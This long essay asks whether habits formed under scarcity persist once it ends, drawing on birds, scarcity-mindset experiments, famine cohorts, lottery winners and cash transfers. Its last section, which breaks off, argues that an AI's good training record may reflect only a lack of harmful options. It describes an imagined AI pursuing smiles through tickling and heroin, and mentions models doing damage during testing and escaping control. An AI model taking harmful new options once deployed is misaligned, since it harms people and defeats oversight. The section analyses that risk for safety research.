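In 2017 Nettle, Andrews and Bateson proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that animals and people store fat as insurance against a shortage when their access to food is unreliable. This response may depend on both inherited and learned behaviour. In the insurance hypothesis, the body responds to signs of how secure food is now, whereas the thrifty-gene hypothesis holds that past famines left people prone to gain weight whatever their circumstances.

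Suppose each day's worth of fat slows a bird down and adds 1 percentage point to its chance of being caught by a hawk. A bird with *n* days of fat starves if it finds no food for the next *n* days.

| Fat carried | Risk of death if half of all days bring no food | Risk of death if one day in ten brings no food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 27% | 3% |
| 6 days | 7.6% | 6% |

A bird does best with six days' fat in the unreliable place and two days' fat in the reliable one. If it moves to the reliable place and stays fat, its risk of death doubles from 3% to 6%. But a bird that slims down too early runs a far greater risk if the bad times return. Given only these two options, it should stay fat if there is at least a one-in-seven chance of the bad times returning. As with the rats, a well-designed animal would persist in some of its old behaviour.

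*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* defines food insecurity as periodic trouble getting enough good food, together with worry about the future, and distinguishes it from constant hunger. A meta-analysis pooling many studies put the odds of being overweight or obese 21% higher for food-insecure people, and about 50% higher for food-insecure women in rich countries. This is puzzling because one would expect food insecurity to make people thin.

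This fits the insurance hypothesis fairly well, but it could also be explained by cheap food, which tends to be fattening. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* found that moderately food-insecure teenagers had 48% higher odds of obesity, while severe insecurity had no significant link with it, and concluded that the quality of food matters more than the quantity. If fat were insurance, one might expect the least secure teenagers to carry the most, unless they couldn't get enough food to store any. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, from an upper-middle-income country, found a higher risk of obesity with severe insecurity in both sexes. It also suggests that bread and high-energy snacks may be a cause, and says the insurance hypothesis has support from animal experiments but no clear physiological mechanism.

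Starlings offer some help with the mechanism because food purchases can't explain their weight gain. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* found that starlings with an unreliable food supply can be keener to forage yet eat less overall. They may gain weight by using less energy or by getting more out of each meal. The paper cites a similar pattern in children. Girls who became food-insecure gained weight without eating more, and boys kept their weight while eating less. The paper treats the link between food insecurity and weight as confined to women, though the study from the upper-middle-income country found it in both sexes. If some men respond like those boys, researchers who only weigh people would miss the effect. The starling study was exploratory and needs repeating.

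This evidence covers the effects of food insecurity while it lasts or soon after it starts. A test for carry-over would make the food supply reliable again and measure how long the birds kept the extra fat, ideally comparing birds with different histories of shortage. The insurance hypothesis predicts that animals will lose the fat once they have good reason to trust their food supply, and that they will lose it more slowly after a long run of bad years than after a short one.

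## Experiments on people short of money or time

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that having too little of something, such as money, time or food, occupies a person's thoughts. Someone who can't pay the rent, for example, keeps thinking about it. This has some benefits, since people short of money tend to know what things cost. But it leaves less attention for everything else, so the same person may forget a clinic appointment or overlook the interest rate on a loan. They call this narrowing of attention "tunnelling" and the general loss of mental capacity a "bandwidth tax".

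The theory's best-known application is to debt. A person focused on today's shortage may take out an expensive short-term loan and neglect the problem it will create next month. Busy people do something similar when they ask for an extension on one deadline and leave themselves less time for the next.

Mullainathan and Shafir attribute the mindset to a person's situation, not the type of person they are. *Scarcity*, a set of FDIC slides on the theory, includes the line "this is not about the poor – it's about being poor". If so, a rich person who suddenly has to find a huge sum should start to tunnel, and a poor person who becomes able to pay the bills should stop. The theory therefore predicts that people will adapt when their constraints loosen. Their debts may last for years, but a debt is still a constraint, which is different from a habit that is no longer useful.

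### Making players rich or poor

In 2012 Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published five experiments in which they randomly gave players a small or large budget in a game. In one, 68 people played a video game in which they fired blueberries from a slingshot at targets. "Poor" players had 30 shots, three per level, and "rich" players had 150, or 15 per level. Players could move on early and save their unused shots. Some could also borrow, but each borrowed shot used up two from their total budget.

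Poor players took longer to aim, typically about 3.2 seconds for the first shot of a level compared with 2.3 for rich players. They also scored more points per shot and borrowed a much larger share of their budget. Being able to borrow lowered poor players' scores but made little difference to rich players' scores.

Other experiments used a trivia game to make time scarce, giving "poor" players 15 seconds per round and "rich" players 50. The poor players borrowed more here too. In one version, each round's allowance was the time left divided by the rounds left, so players who borrowed early had less time later, and the poor players fell steadily further into debt.

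The remaining experiment measured attention after the scarcity was over. Players had either 84 or 280 guesses in a word game, then took the same attention test, in which they pressed a key on the same side as a shape or on the opposite side. Those with 84 guesses did worse, and the researchers concluded that intense focus on the game had tired them.

Camerer and colleagues repeated that last experiment in 2018 and found no such effect. In response, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reran all five experiments online, with roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each, and reported the results in *An exercise in self-replication* (2019).

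| Result | Poor, 2012 | Rich, 2012 | Poor, rerun | Rich, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the attention test, out of 80 | 45 | 53 | 44 | 42 |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 1.91 |
| Share of shots borrowed | 24% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of time borrowed | 22% | 8% | 29% | 8% |

Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two did not replicate. The effects were often smaller than in 2012. Poor players still borrowed too much and aimed more slowly, but there was less evidence that attention was responsible. In 2012, poor players who aimed for longer on a level also borrowed more on it, as expected if focusing on the present makes people neglect the future. In the rerun, this correlation was almost exactly zero. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir accept that the evidence for neglect is weaker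 and say it needs further testing.

### Same rule, smaller budget

There may be a simpler explanation for the blueberry results. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalyzed the data shot by shot. Players averaged 2.8 points on their first shot of a level and 1.8 on their third, because there were fewer targets left to hit. By the fifteenth shot, the rich averaged only 0.7. The poor had a better average per shot because they never got to take the later, lower-scoring shots. On the first three shots of a level, which both groups could take, the poor did no better than the rich.

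Similarly, the poor borrowed more often overall because they had more opportunities to. A player could borrow only after using up the level's allowance, which happened to the poor on 45% of levels and to the rich on 2%. When they could borrow, the rich always did, while the poor did so 69% of the time.

Suppose every player follows the same rule and fires five shots per level. A rich player never needs to borrow. A poor player borrows two shots on every level and repays four, so each level uses seven shots from a budget of 30. The poor player runs out after about four levels and looks reckless, despite following the same rule as the rich player.

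tho Pesch and colleagues admit that few rich players ever had the chance to borrow, and those who did may have been unusual. They therefore ran a new experiment in which both groups got equally many offers of insurance against a future loss of points. Eight of the offers were worth taking and two were scams. The poor bought 4.7 of the good policies on average and the rich 4.9, which is no meaningful difference. The poor bought fewer of the scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor should have bought less of the good insurance.

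Tunnelling may still occur in some settings. In an eye-tracking study by Tomm and Zhao, people with a small budget spent more of their time looking at menu prices and less looking at information about a discount. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir count this as evidence of neglect, but tho Pesch and colleagues point out that these people were no less likely to ask for the discount. They also cite evidence that people notice unexpected events, such as a gorilla walking through a video, more often just before payday, which is hard to reconcile with tunnelling.

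The dispute is about why the poor players behaved as they did, but both sides should expect them to change quickly if their budget grew. If scarcity had put them in a special frame of mind, a larger budget should end it. If they were following the same rule as everyone else, they would have nothing to unlearn. Neither the 2012 experiments nor the reruns tested this, because every player kept their starting budget until the end. The attention test came closest, since players took it after playing under scarcity, and the researchers found no lasting harm when they repeated it with a large sample. But that test measured fatigue rather than a habit of hoarding or rushing, so it is weak evidence about carry-over. A better test would raise a poor player's allowance from three shots to 15 halfway through and compare their play in the remaining levels with that of someone who had 15 all along.

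### Thinking about scarcity

Many other experiments make people feel poor by asking them to remember or imagine a shortage. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021) reports attempts by O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues to replicate 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 experiments. They chose at random among the eligible studies in each paper and used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Only four of the 20 replications found a statistically significant effect. Sixteen effects were smaller than the original, and six were in the opposite direction.

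In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), the team acknowledged that two of the original studies had found no significant effect, so only 18 had a positive result to reproduce. They also withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's, ran it again, and fixed errors in two others. The fixes hardly changed the estimated effects. The original theorists, who had found those errors, objected to the audit as a whole in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

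Four out of 20 would be an unfair score for the theory, because the studies covered subjects as different as physical pain and taste in consumer goods, and all of the replications took place online. In three of the four successes, people were made to think about financial limits and then make a financial or consumer decision. It's not very surprising that people thinking about being short of money spend it differently, and a general loss of mental capacity isn't needed to explain it.

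A recent experiment in poorer communities also had mixed results. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, asked 479 adults in two rural regions of China to imagine an urgent expense. Half imagined a large one, such as ¥20,000 within a week, and the other half imagined one of ¥1,000. All of them then solved visual puzzles that test reasoning. In Yunnan, people who imagined the large expense got 54.6% right, compared with 61.5% for the others. In Shaanxi, where average household income was less than half as high, the two groups' scores did not differ meaningfully.

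People in Shaanxi reported much more stress about the large bill, just as people in Yunnan did, which suggests they weren't already too worried for an imaginary bill to matter. The number of days since someone was last paid made no significant difference to the effect in either region. The large bill didn't change how people gambled with money, although in Yunnan it made them more likely to choose the safest vaccine in a hypothetical choice. As with the hungry birds, scarcity doesn't seem to change attitudes to risk in a consistent direction.

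Researchers who ask people to imagine a bill can at best learn how worry affects them while it lasts. To learn how relief affects people, they need to study people who actually receive money.

### Before and after the harvest

Sugar-cane farmers are paid at harvest, so the same person is poor shortly before it and comparatively rich soon after. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested Indian farmers before and after the harvest. The farmers scored lower before it on tests of reasoning and of cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, describe the difference as surprisingly large, comparable to the effect of losing a night's sleep.

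That comparison is a little awkward, because farmers preparing for a harvest may really be losing sleep. The work itself may also put them under stress. And in any before-and-after study, people may do better the second time because they have seen the test before. These changes happen at the same time as the money arrives, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects.

In another well-known objection, which Collins recounts in *Scarcity*, Wicherts and Scholten found that some of the results depended on sorting people into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes. Mani and colleagues replied by pooling three experiments, which brought the effect back, though Collins thinks this still raises doubts about how robust it is. The criticism seems to apply to the paper's laboratory experiments and not to the farmers, whose own earlier scores served as the comparison.

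Later harvest studies found an effect in Zambia and Uganda but not in Brazil, and Szecsi and colleagues call the largest Ugandan effect unrealistically large. When they combined the harvest studies, the average effect was about zero, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm. There were also strong signs that small studies reported bigger effects, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished.

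### Around payday

Payday allows a cleaner comparison because work and sleep needn't change much from one week to the next. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) compared low-income Americans in the week before payday with others in the week after it, and found no difference in cognitive performance or in the quality of decisions.

Szecsi and colleagues pooled the payday studies and found moderate evidence against an effect of payday on cognition. The combined data were between five and six times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. However, fewer than half of their alternative analyses supported the same conclusion, and the rest were inconclusive.

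Payday may hardly loosen the constraint, because people already count on a regular wage or because the bills that are due take most of it. If so, the theory would predict no effect. But this defence needs an independent measure of how much relief people felt. Otherwise anyone could explain away a failed test by saying that the money wasn't enough. Szecsi and colleagues compared routine income with unexpected money, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the difference mattered.

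### Paying workers four days early

The most informative study in this group varied when people were paid but not how much. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, hired 408 low-income men in Odisha, India, to stitch leaves into disposable plates for restaurants. The job lasted two weeks during a season with little farm work, and paid a basic wage plus a fixed amount per plate. On a typical day, about half of the men said they had worried about money while working.

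Some men received all their pay on the twelfth and last working day. Others received their earnings so far on the eighth or ninth day, and the rest on the last day. The early payment was about as much as they had typically earned in the month before the study. On the day of the early payment, they spent 70% more on household items than the other men did, and over three days they were much more likely to pay off part of a loan.

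From the next day, their output was 6.9% higher than that of the men who were still waiting. The effect was roughly twice as large, in standard deviations, among the poorer workers, who started with fewer assets and less cash on hand.

Gratitude or trust in the employer is an unlikely explanation, because the men learned on day five when they would be paid, and this news alone had no detectable effect. Better food couldn't have made them faster overnight either. An ordinary economic model predicts a very slight fall in effort, because someone who has just been paid needs the next rupee a little less.

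The plates contain some evidence about attention. A distracted worker uses more leaves and stitches than necessary and leaves pairs of holes where he has pulled out a mistake. These signs became less common after the early payment, but the change was statistically uncertain across the whole group (*p* = 0.09) and clearer among the poorer men (*p* = 0.04). When the researchers raised the pay per plate, the men made more plates without becoming more careful, so the early payment seems to have improved their attention in a way that a stronger incentive did not.

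The relief itself probably changed how the men worked, and within a day. The evidence that it did so by affecting their attention is weaker. A moneylender also stops harassing a man who has repaid him, so the men's circumstances improved along with their state of mind.

### How long anyone has watched

The early-payment result fits the theory's prediction of quick adaptation and resembles how Sonnet 4.5 stopped rushing once its context window looked larger. But the researchers could compare the two groups for only three or four days before everyone had been paid. The payday comparison covered only a week on either side of payday, and a poor player in the trivia game had only five minutes in total.

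None of these studies can show whether people adapt completely. Suppose a worried worker makes 100 plates, and an equally skilled worker who has never had money troubles makes 115. If early pay raises the first worker's output to 107, a gap of eight plates remains. Kaur and colleagues compared men who had been paid with men who were still waiting, so they could measure a gain like the first worker's but not the gap that remained. The starling experiments did include a comparison with siblings that had an easier start in life.

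The relief was also temporary. A farmer knows after the harvest that another lean season is coming, and a worker with a two-week job will soon need a new one. Both have good reason to stay thrifty, so their thrift wouldn't be evidence of carry-over.

Combining the studies doesn't solve this. Szecsi and colleagues pooled 26 results covering 30,341 people and found an average benefit of 0.06 standard deviations, too small and uncertain to establish that there is any effect. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person with more money would outscore one with less about 52% of the time. When a study had tested people more than once, Szecsi and colleagues used the test closest to when the money arrived, because the theory predicts the largest effect then. That is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it leaves out the later tests, which would show whether the effect lasted.

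Timing may explain one of their results. They found moderate evidence of a benefit from sums smaller than a month's income, but inconclusive evidence for larger sums, where one would expect the reverse. They suggest that studies of small sums may have tested people sooner, and the benefit might fade as people spend the money or get used to having it. The studies reported their timing too vaguely to check this.

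Poverty may also have lasting effects that don't come from a scarcity mindset. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of mostly correlational studies covering 111,852 people, found that those facing scarcity scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests. After accounting for education, the gap was 0.15. Early wages can help someone pay off debts but can't make up for years of missed schooling. If their scores stay low after the money arrives, the cause may therefore be a lack of education, which a researcher who ignored schooling could easily mistake for a lasting scarcity mindset.

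## People whose constraints were lifted

Researchers have followed people for years or decades after famines, market recoveries and lottery wins, much longer than in the harvest and payday studies. They have less control over the comparison, though, because people who lived through a famine may differ in other ways from people who didn't.

### Bodies that grew up hungry

Hales and Barker (1992), in *Type 2 (non-insulin-dependent) diabetes mellitus*, proposed that a badly fed fetus or infant has to limit its growth, with permanent effects. They called this the thrifty phenotype hypothesis. In their account, the pancreas develops fewer beta cells, which make insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood. Someone who stays underfed needs little insulin, so having few beta cells does no harm. If food becomes plentiful, the pancreas can't make enough insulin, and the person develops type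 2 diabetes.

Human cells go through about 42 rounds of division before birth and only about five afterwards. By age one, a child has at least half an adult's beta cells, so better food later may come too late.

Hales and Barker's own evidence came from 370 men in Hertfordshire, England, where health workers had weighed every baby since 1911. In their sixties, 40% of the men who had weighed 2.5 kg or less at birth had high blood sugar after a sugary drink, compared with 14% of those who had weighed over 4.3 kg. But a baby can be small for reasons other than its mother's diet.

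Hales and Barker also pointed to Nauru, a Pacific island that went hungry before and during the Second World War and then grew rich from phosphate mining. Diabetes became epidemic there. If early hunger was the cause, the disease should have become rarer once babies born in the good years grew up, and it did, although obesity hadn't declined. The researchers who surveyed the island thought instead that diabetes had declined because people with the disease had been having fewer children. Hales and Barker considered the fall too large and too fast for that explanation.

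A small pancreas is carry-over only if it was suited to scarcity. It may have freed scarce protein for the brain, or it may have been an injury that did no harm until food became plentiful. We can't tell which from the evidence for later disease.

### Two famines with different endings

Two wartime famines allow a rough test, because food became plentiful soon after one of them. In the western Netherlands, official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day in November 1944 and stayed between 400 and 800 for most of the next six months. After the liberation in May 1945, rations rose above 2,000 calories a day by June, according to Bleker, de Rooij and colleagues (2021), in *Cohort profile*.

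The siege of Leningrad lasted 872 days. In the worst winter, 1941–42, most people got about 300 calories a day, and babies born then faced many more months of hunger. *Does malnutrition in utero determine diabetes and coronary heart disease in adulthood?* (Stanner, Bulmer and colleagues, 1997) examined 169 people whose mothers were pregnant during the siege and 192 who were already babies when it began.

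Researchers in both places gave people in their early fifties a glucose drink and measured their blood sugar two hours later. *Fetal programming and the Leningrad Siege study* (Stanner and Yudkin, 2001) gives the averages in millimoles per litre.

| When the famine struck | Netherlands | Leningrad |
|---|---|---|
| After birth | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Late in the pregnancy | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| In mid-pregnancy | 6.1 | 6.1 |

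The Dutch results fit the hypothesis. *Glucose tolerance in adults after prenatal exposure to famine* (1998) reports that exposed people who had become obese had especially high blood sugar. Dutch people exposed early in pregnancy also had more coronary heart disease at 50 than the unexposed (8.8% against 3.2%). But in Leningrad, people exposed before birth had no more diabetes or heart disease than those exposed only as infants.

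Stanner and Yudkin suggest that hunger before birth does the most harm when a child then eats well and grows fast to catch up, which was possible for Dutch children but not for those in Leningrad. The harm would come from a mismatch between the conditions the body had developed for and those it later met. The Leningrad data offer a little support for this, since obesity raised blood pressure more in people who had starved before birth.

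But the two famines also differed in other ways. Mothers in Leningrad had probably been underfed before the siege, their rations were almost entirely bread, and far more people died, so the survivors may have been unusually tough. Only 44% of the people invited for examination came. Most of them were women, in whom poor early growth seems to have weaker effects.

The comparison group in Leningrad is a bigger problem, because its members had starved as infants. Stanner and colleagues also examined 188 people born outside the siege, whose blood sugar averaged 5.7, compared with 6.1 for those exposed before birth. That gap is about as large as the Dutch one. It may mean nothing, since it wasn't statistically significant and the people born outside the siege came from an eye clinic and local workplaces. But it makes Leningrad weaker evidence that continued hunger protects people.

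Scarcity eventually ended in Leningrad too. By their fifties, the women in all three groups were slightly overweight on average. If mismatch explains the contrast, it must matter how soon after birth food becomes plentiful, not just whether it does.

### Other famines, and a sugar ration

The largest study so far, *Fetal exposure to the Ukraine famine of 1932–1933* by Lumey, Li and colleagues, linked 128,225 cases of diabetes to about 10.2 million births. People conceived at the height of the famine had more than twice the odds of diabetes, and the increase was greater in provinces where more people had died.

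Such a close match with place and month of birth is hard to explain without the famine. But Lumey and colleagues found no increase after exposure in late pregnancy or infancy, while blood sugar among the Dutch was highest after exposure in late pregnancy. Selection could also play a part, because births in the worst-hit regions fell to 22% of their usual number nine months after the famine, and the parents who did conceive may have been unusual.

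Researchers can also study mismatch in emigrants who went hungry as children and later moved to a rich country. In *Early Life Exposure to the Great Chinese Famine and Cardiometabolic Outcomes*, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) followed people born in China who had moved to Ontario, Canada. Those exposed to the 1959–61 famine before birth developed diabetes at a 58% higher rate than people of similar age with no early exposure. Two large studies of people who had stayed in China found increases of 25% and 17%.

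Mismatch predicts this, but doctors in Ontario may also diagnose a larger share of diabetes cases. Cao and colleagues inferred famine exposure from year of birth, and they didn't know which province people came from or what they ate. The association was also stronger in recent immigrants, who had spent less time in Canada. The famine did not raise the rate of hospital treatment for heart attacks and strokes.

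A more direct test is whether early famine does extra harm to people who later move somewhere richer. *Great leap forward famine exposure and urban-rural migration* (Luo and Kuo, 2024) looked for this among Chinese people who had moved from the countryside to cities. City living was associated with more diabetes overall, but the study found no sign that this association was stronger for people exposed to famine before birth. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

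Sugar rationing in Britain kept consumption within today's health guidelines. When rationing ended in September 1953, consumption nearly doubled. Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) compared adults conceived just before and just after that date. Those who spent their early life under rationing were 35% less likely to develop diabetes and 20% less likely to develop high blood pressure, according to Popular Science's *Studying WWII-era rationing shows that sugar is dangerous even in utero*.

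These children also went from less sugar to more, apparently without harm from the mismatch. The ration left them enough sugar to grow on. More would probably not have improved their health, and might even have harmed it. Early limits seem to cause later harm only if they deprive people of something they need.

### Genes for a hungrier world

The geneticist James Neel had proposed the thrifty gene hypothesis in 1962, which holds that past famines favoured people who ate eagerly and stored fat efficiently. A thrifty gene would last much longer than a thrifty phenotype, which could disappear within a generation of good nutrition because it develops afresh in each child.

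The biologist John Speakman objected that the timing doesn't work. Suppose a serious famine comes once a century, and carriers of a thrifty gene are 1% more likely to survive each one. A gene that starts in one person in 1,000 would spread to only about one in 370 after 10,000 years of farming. After two million years, practically everyone would carry it, and if such genes were enough to cause obesity, practically everyone would be obese.

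The objection depends on the size of the advantage. At 10% per famine, the same gene would reach about 93% of people in those 10,000 years. *Fatness and fitness* explains why Speakman's critics argue that deaths are the wrong measure: famine also prevents births, especially among lean people. The collapse of births in Ukraine shows that this effect can be very large, but it doesn't show that fatter women were spared.

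Speakman's own "drifty gene" hypothesis is that once early humans had fire and could hunt in groups, predators no longer caught the fat ones, so genes for fatness could spread by chance. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* describes work from Speakman's group on nine gene variants that affect body weight and show signs of selection. Selection had favoured leanness in five of them. That counts against a general history of selection for fatness, but nine variants are a small sample. If Speakman is right, modern obesity owes little to adaptation to famine, so it isn't a carry-over from scarcity.

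### Investors who remember bad years

People can also learn caution from a bad period and keep it afterwards. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) studied American households surveyed between 1960 and 2007. For each household, they averaged the stock returns over its members' lifetimes, weighting recent years more heavily. People who had lived through lower returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. Share ownership was about ten percentage points lower among people near the bottom of the range of experienced returns than among those near the top.

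Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age and survey year, because old people may simply be more cautious than young ones and everyone may be cautious in a bad year. They relied on how the gap between generations changed. Young households owned relatively few shares in the early 1980s, when their experience was mostly of the disappointing 1970s, and relatively many in the late 1990s, after a long boom.

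The influence of early experience fades slowly. If the weight given to each year fell in a straight line from last year back to birth, the year a 60-year-old turned 20 would count about a third as much as last year. Malmendier and Nagel estimated weights that fall somewhat faster. An early crash could still affect a person's investments several decades later, but a long run of good years would outweigh it.

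This is a kind of carry-over, although the investors had lacked good returns and not necessarily money. It is partly sensible, since nobody knows what shares will do next and past returns are evidence. Their mistake is to give extra weight to the returns they lived through when earlier returns are also on record.

The effect isn't universal. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among those raised in the communist East. What people learn from a bad economic period may depend on what they were taught about markets.

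*Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (2021), a Swedish lottery study by Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, found that a $150,000 prize raised share ownership by only 12 percentage points among players who had owned none. A standard economic model predicted a much larger rise, even with very high costs of starting to invest. Lack of money had therefore not been the main obstacle for most of them. By the model's standard, the winners underused the opportunity to invest, and pessimism about returns seems to be part of the reason. The study didn't establish whether bad years had made them pessimistic.

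### Eating without being hungry

Childhood poverty may leave people with a habit of eating even when they don't need the energy. In *Low Childhood Socioeconomic Status Promotes Eating in the Absence of Energy Need* (2016), Hill, Prokosch and colleagues gave some people a sugary soft drink and others calorie-free sparkling water, then offered them all snacks. People who grew up in better-off families ate less after the sugary drink. People who grew up in poorer families ate about as much after either drink, and their present wealth made little difference.

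Eating whenever food is available is a good rule for a child who can't count on the next meal. In an adult with a full fridge, it looks like a carry-over from childhood, similar to the starlings from competitive nests that ate more bitter mealworms as adults. The human evidence is weaker because researchers couldn't assign people to richer or poorer childhoods. Poorer families may differ in their genes, cooking or mealtime rules, and participants reported their childhood wealth from memory. The samples were also small. Under the insurance hypothesis, such eating would result from current food insecurity, which the researchers measured only indirectly.

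### Winning the lottery

A lottery is close to an ideal experiment because chance decides who gets the money. Lottery players differ from people who don't play, so the fairest comparison is between winners of large and small prizes, or between players who held the same number of tickets.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues have compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning and followed them through government records. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) reports that winners worked a little less, earning roughly $1,000 less a year for every $100,000 they won. The drop was immediate, lasted for years, and was similar for men and women and for young and old.

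Most winners thus spread the benefit over many years, much as an economist would advise. In a later study, large prizes made winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. The prizes had no clear effect on how long winners lived, so receiving a sum of money in adulthood doesn't quickly produce the longer life associated with wealth in Sweden.

*The Ticket to Easy Street?* (Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba, 2011) compared Florida lottery players who had won between $50,000 and $150,000 with players who had won less than $10,000. The large winners were about half as likely to go bankrupt in the first two years, but their bankruptcy rate was higher three to five years after the win, by enough to cancel the earlier benefit. The typical large prize would have paid off all of a bankrupt player's unsecured debts, yet large winners who went bankrupt had about as much debt and as few assets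 as small winners who did.

Spending money as soon as it arrives can be a habit of scarcity, since savings are hard to protect from creditors and needy relatives. But the researchers couldn't observe the winners' earlier lives or how they spent the money, and someone who had always been bad with money would also spend it quickly. Bankruptcy records also contain no information about the great majority of winners, who never went bankrupt.

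### Footballers with short careers

American football players earn a great deal for a few years and much less afterwards. A typical six-year career brought in about $3.2 million, which would provide $64,000 a year for 50 years, ignoring tax and interest. *Bankruptcy Rates among NFL Players with Short-Lived Income Spikes* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2015) followed every player drafted from 1996 to 2003. About 16% had gone bankrupt within 12 years of retiring. Players with long careers and high earnings were nearly as likely to go bankrupt as the others.

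The study doesn't show that poor childhoods caused the players' trouble, because it didn't compare players who had grown up poor with those who hadn't. It also had no control group like Florida's small winners. The players' trouble began when their income fell, so they may have learned the harmful habit while their income was high. The agents in Tree Gridworld made a similar mistake when they kept chopping as fast as they had when trees were abundant.

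### Cash for poor households

Cash transfers to poor people rarely seem to increase spending on alcohol and tobacco, though policymakers have often worried that they would. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2017) reviewed 19 studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia, many of them randomised trials. Almost all found that transfers left this spending unchanged or reduced it. The two exceptions found small increases, and neither was an experiment.

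People may under-report what they drink, and some programmes told recipients that the money was for their children. Even so, the review is good evidence against a common form of the overreach story, in which only poverty kept people from bad habits.

In the largest recent American trial of guaranteed income, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the transfers. They used much of the freed time for leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. Because the payments were temporary, recipients had good reason to keep their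 jobs.

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Kenya that compared villages where adults were promised small monthly payments for 12 years with villages where adults were promised the same payments for two years. After two years, both groups had received the same amount, but people promised 12 years of payments had started more businesses and were earning more from them.

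Both groups had received the same amount so far, so the promise of future payments must have made the difference. Recipients with ten more years of payments to come could take risks, while those whose payments were ending had reason to be careful. If the researchers had studied only the two-year villages, they might have mistaken that care for a lasting habit formed by poverty. A third group received about $500 in a single payment and invested at least as much as the 12-year group, so the size of each payment matters too. A lifetime of scarcity doesn't seem to have held any of the three groups back much.

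### Does it matter when scarcity was felt?

The people who adapted best here, the Swedish winners and the Kenyan villagers, received money as adults. The most persistent effects came from hunger before birth and poverty in childhood. A natural explanation is that only early scarcity has permanent effects.

Famine studies support this only in part. In Ontario, the increase in diabetes was 58% for people exposed before birth, 45% for those exposed as children and 37% for those exposed as adolescents. The effect is smaller at later ages, as expected, but a theory about the womb alone can't explain so large an effect in adolescents. *Long term mortality after severe starvation during the siege of Leningrad* (2004) also suggests that starvation around puberty may make people particularly vulnerable to heart disease. Investors show the opposite pattern, since recent returns affect them more than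 early ones do.

What scarcity changed in a person probably matters as much as when it happened. People can't regrow a pancreas, but they can revise a belief about shares or spend a larger income differently. Feedback also helps. A villager who starts a shop soon learns whether it makes money, while someone who never buys shares gets no direct experience of owning them.

The studies can't settle the question, because they measured different outcomes at different ages. Diabetes after a famine and spending after a windfall would probably follow different courses even if both kinds of scarcity had occurred at the same age. Swedish records could provide a better comparison, since they can link lottery winners to their parents' incomes. If winners who grew up poor saved, worked and invested differently from winners of equal means who grew up comfortable, and still did ten years after winning the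 same amount, that would be strong evidence that the effects of childhood scarcity carry over into adulthood.

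## Arguments about AI systems with far more options than in training

Researchers can test what a language model does with ten times as many tokens, or what a villager does with a lump sum, but they mostly can't give an AI system a real chance to rob a bank or escape human control, because a bad result would be the disaster they want to prevent. People therefore mainly argue about what an AI system would do if its constraints loosened that much, though a few recent experiments test parts of the question.

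### The lack-of-opportunity argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Training offers an AI system few harmful options that would succeed.
2. A system that would take such an option and a system that would refuse it therefore behave alike in training and earn the same reward.
3. Deployment adds options, including some harmful ones that would succeed.
4. Training never rewarded or punished the system's behaviour on those options, so its good record may reflect only a lack of opportunity.

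This argument implies only that the system's good record is weak evidence, not that the system has bad intentions. Suppose 10% of systems would take a harmful option half the time if the option were sure to work, and the rest never would. If a system passes 1,000 tests that contain no such option, the chance that it is one of the bad ones is still 10%. If it passes ten tests that each contain one, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

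The first step is weaker than it sounds. Developers isolate models during training, but the incidents they disclosed in 2026 show that models sometimes did real damage during training and testing. The second step has some experimental support from the keys-and-chests agents, whose wrong goal barely hurt their performance until keys became plentiful. The third step describes how companies release models.

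Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Training changes a single network that produces all of the system's behaviour, so rewarding honesty in small matters may well affect what the system does in large ones. The open question is how far such effects reach.

### Yudkowsky's "context disaster"

In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines programmers who train an AI to make people smile. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Then it gets control of some robots and discovers tickling, which the programmers stop. Later it learns about heroin as another way to produce smiles. Its goal stays the same throughout as its options expand.

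| Option | Smiles | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Do the assigned work well | 10 | +10 |
| Tickle people | 30 | −5 |
| Give people heroin | 500 | −1,000 |

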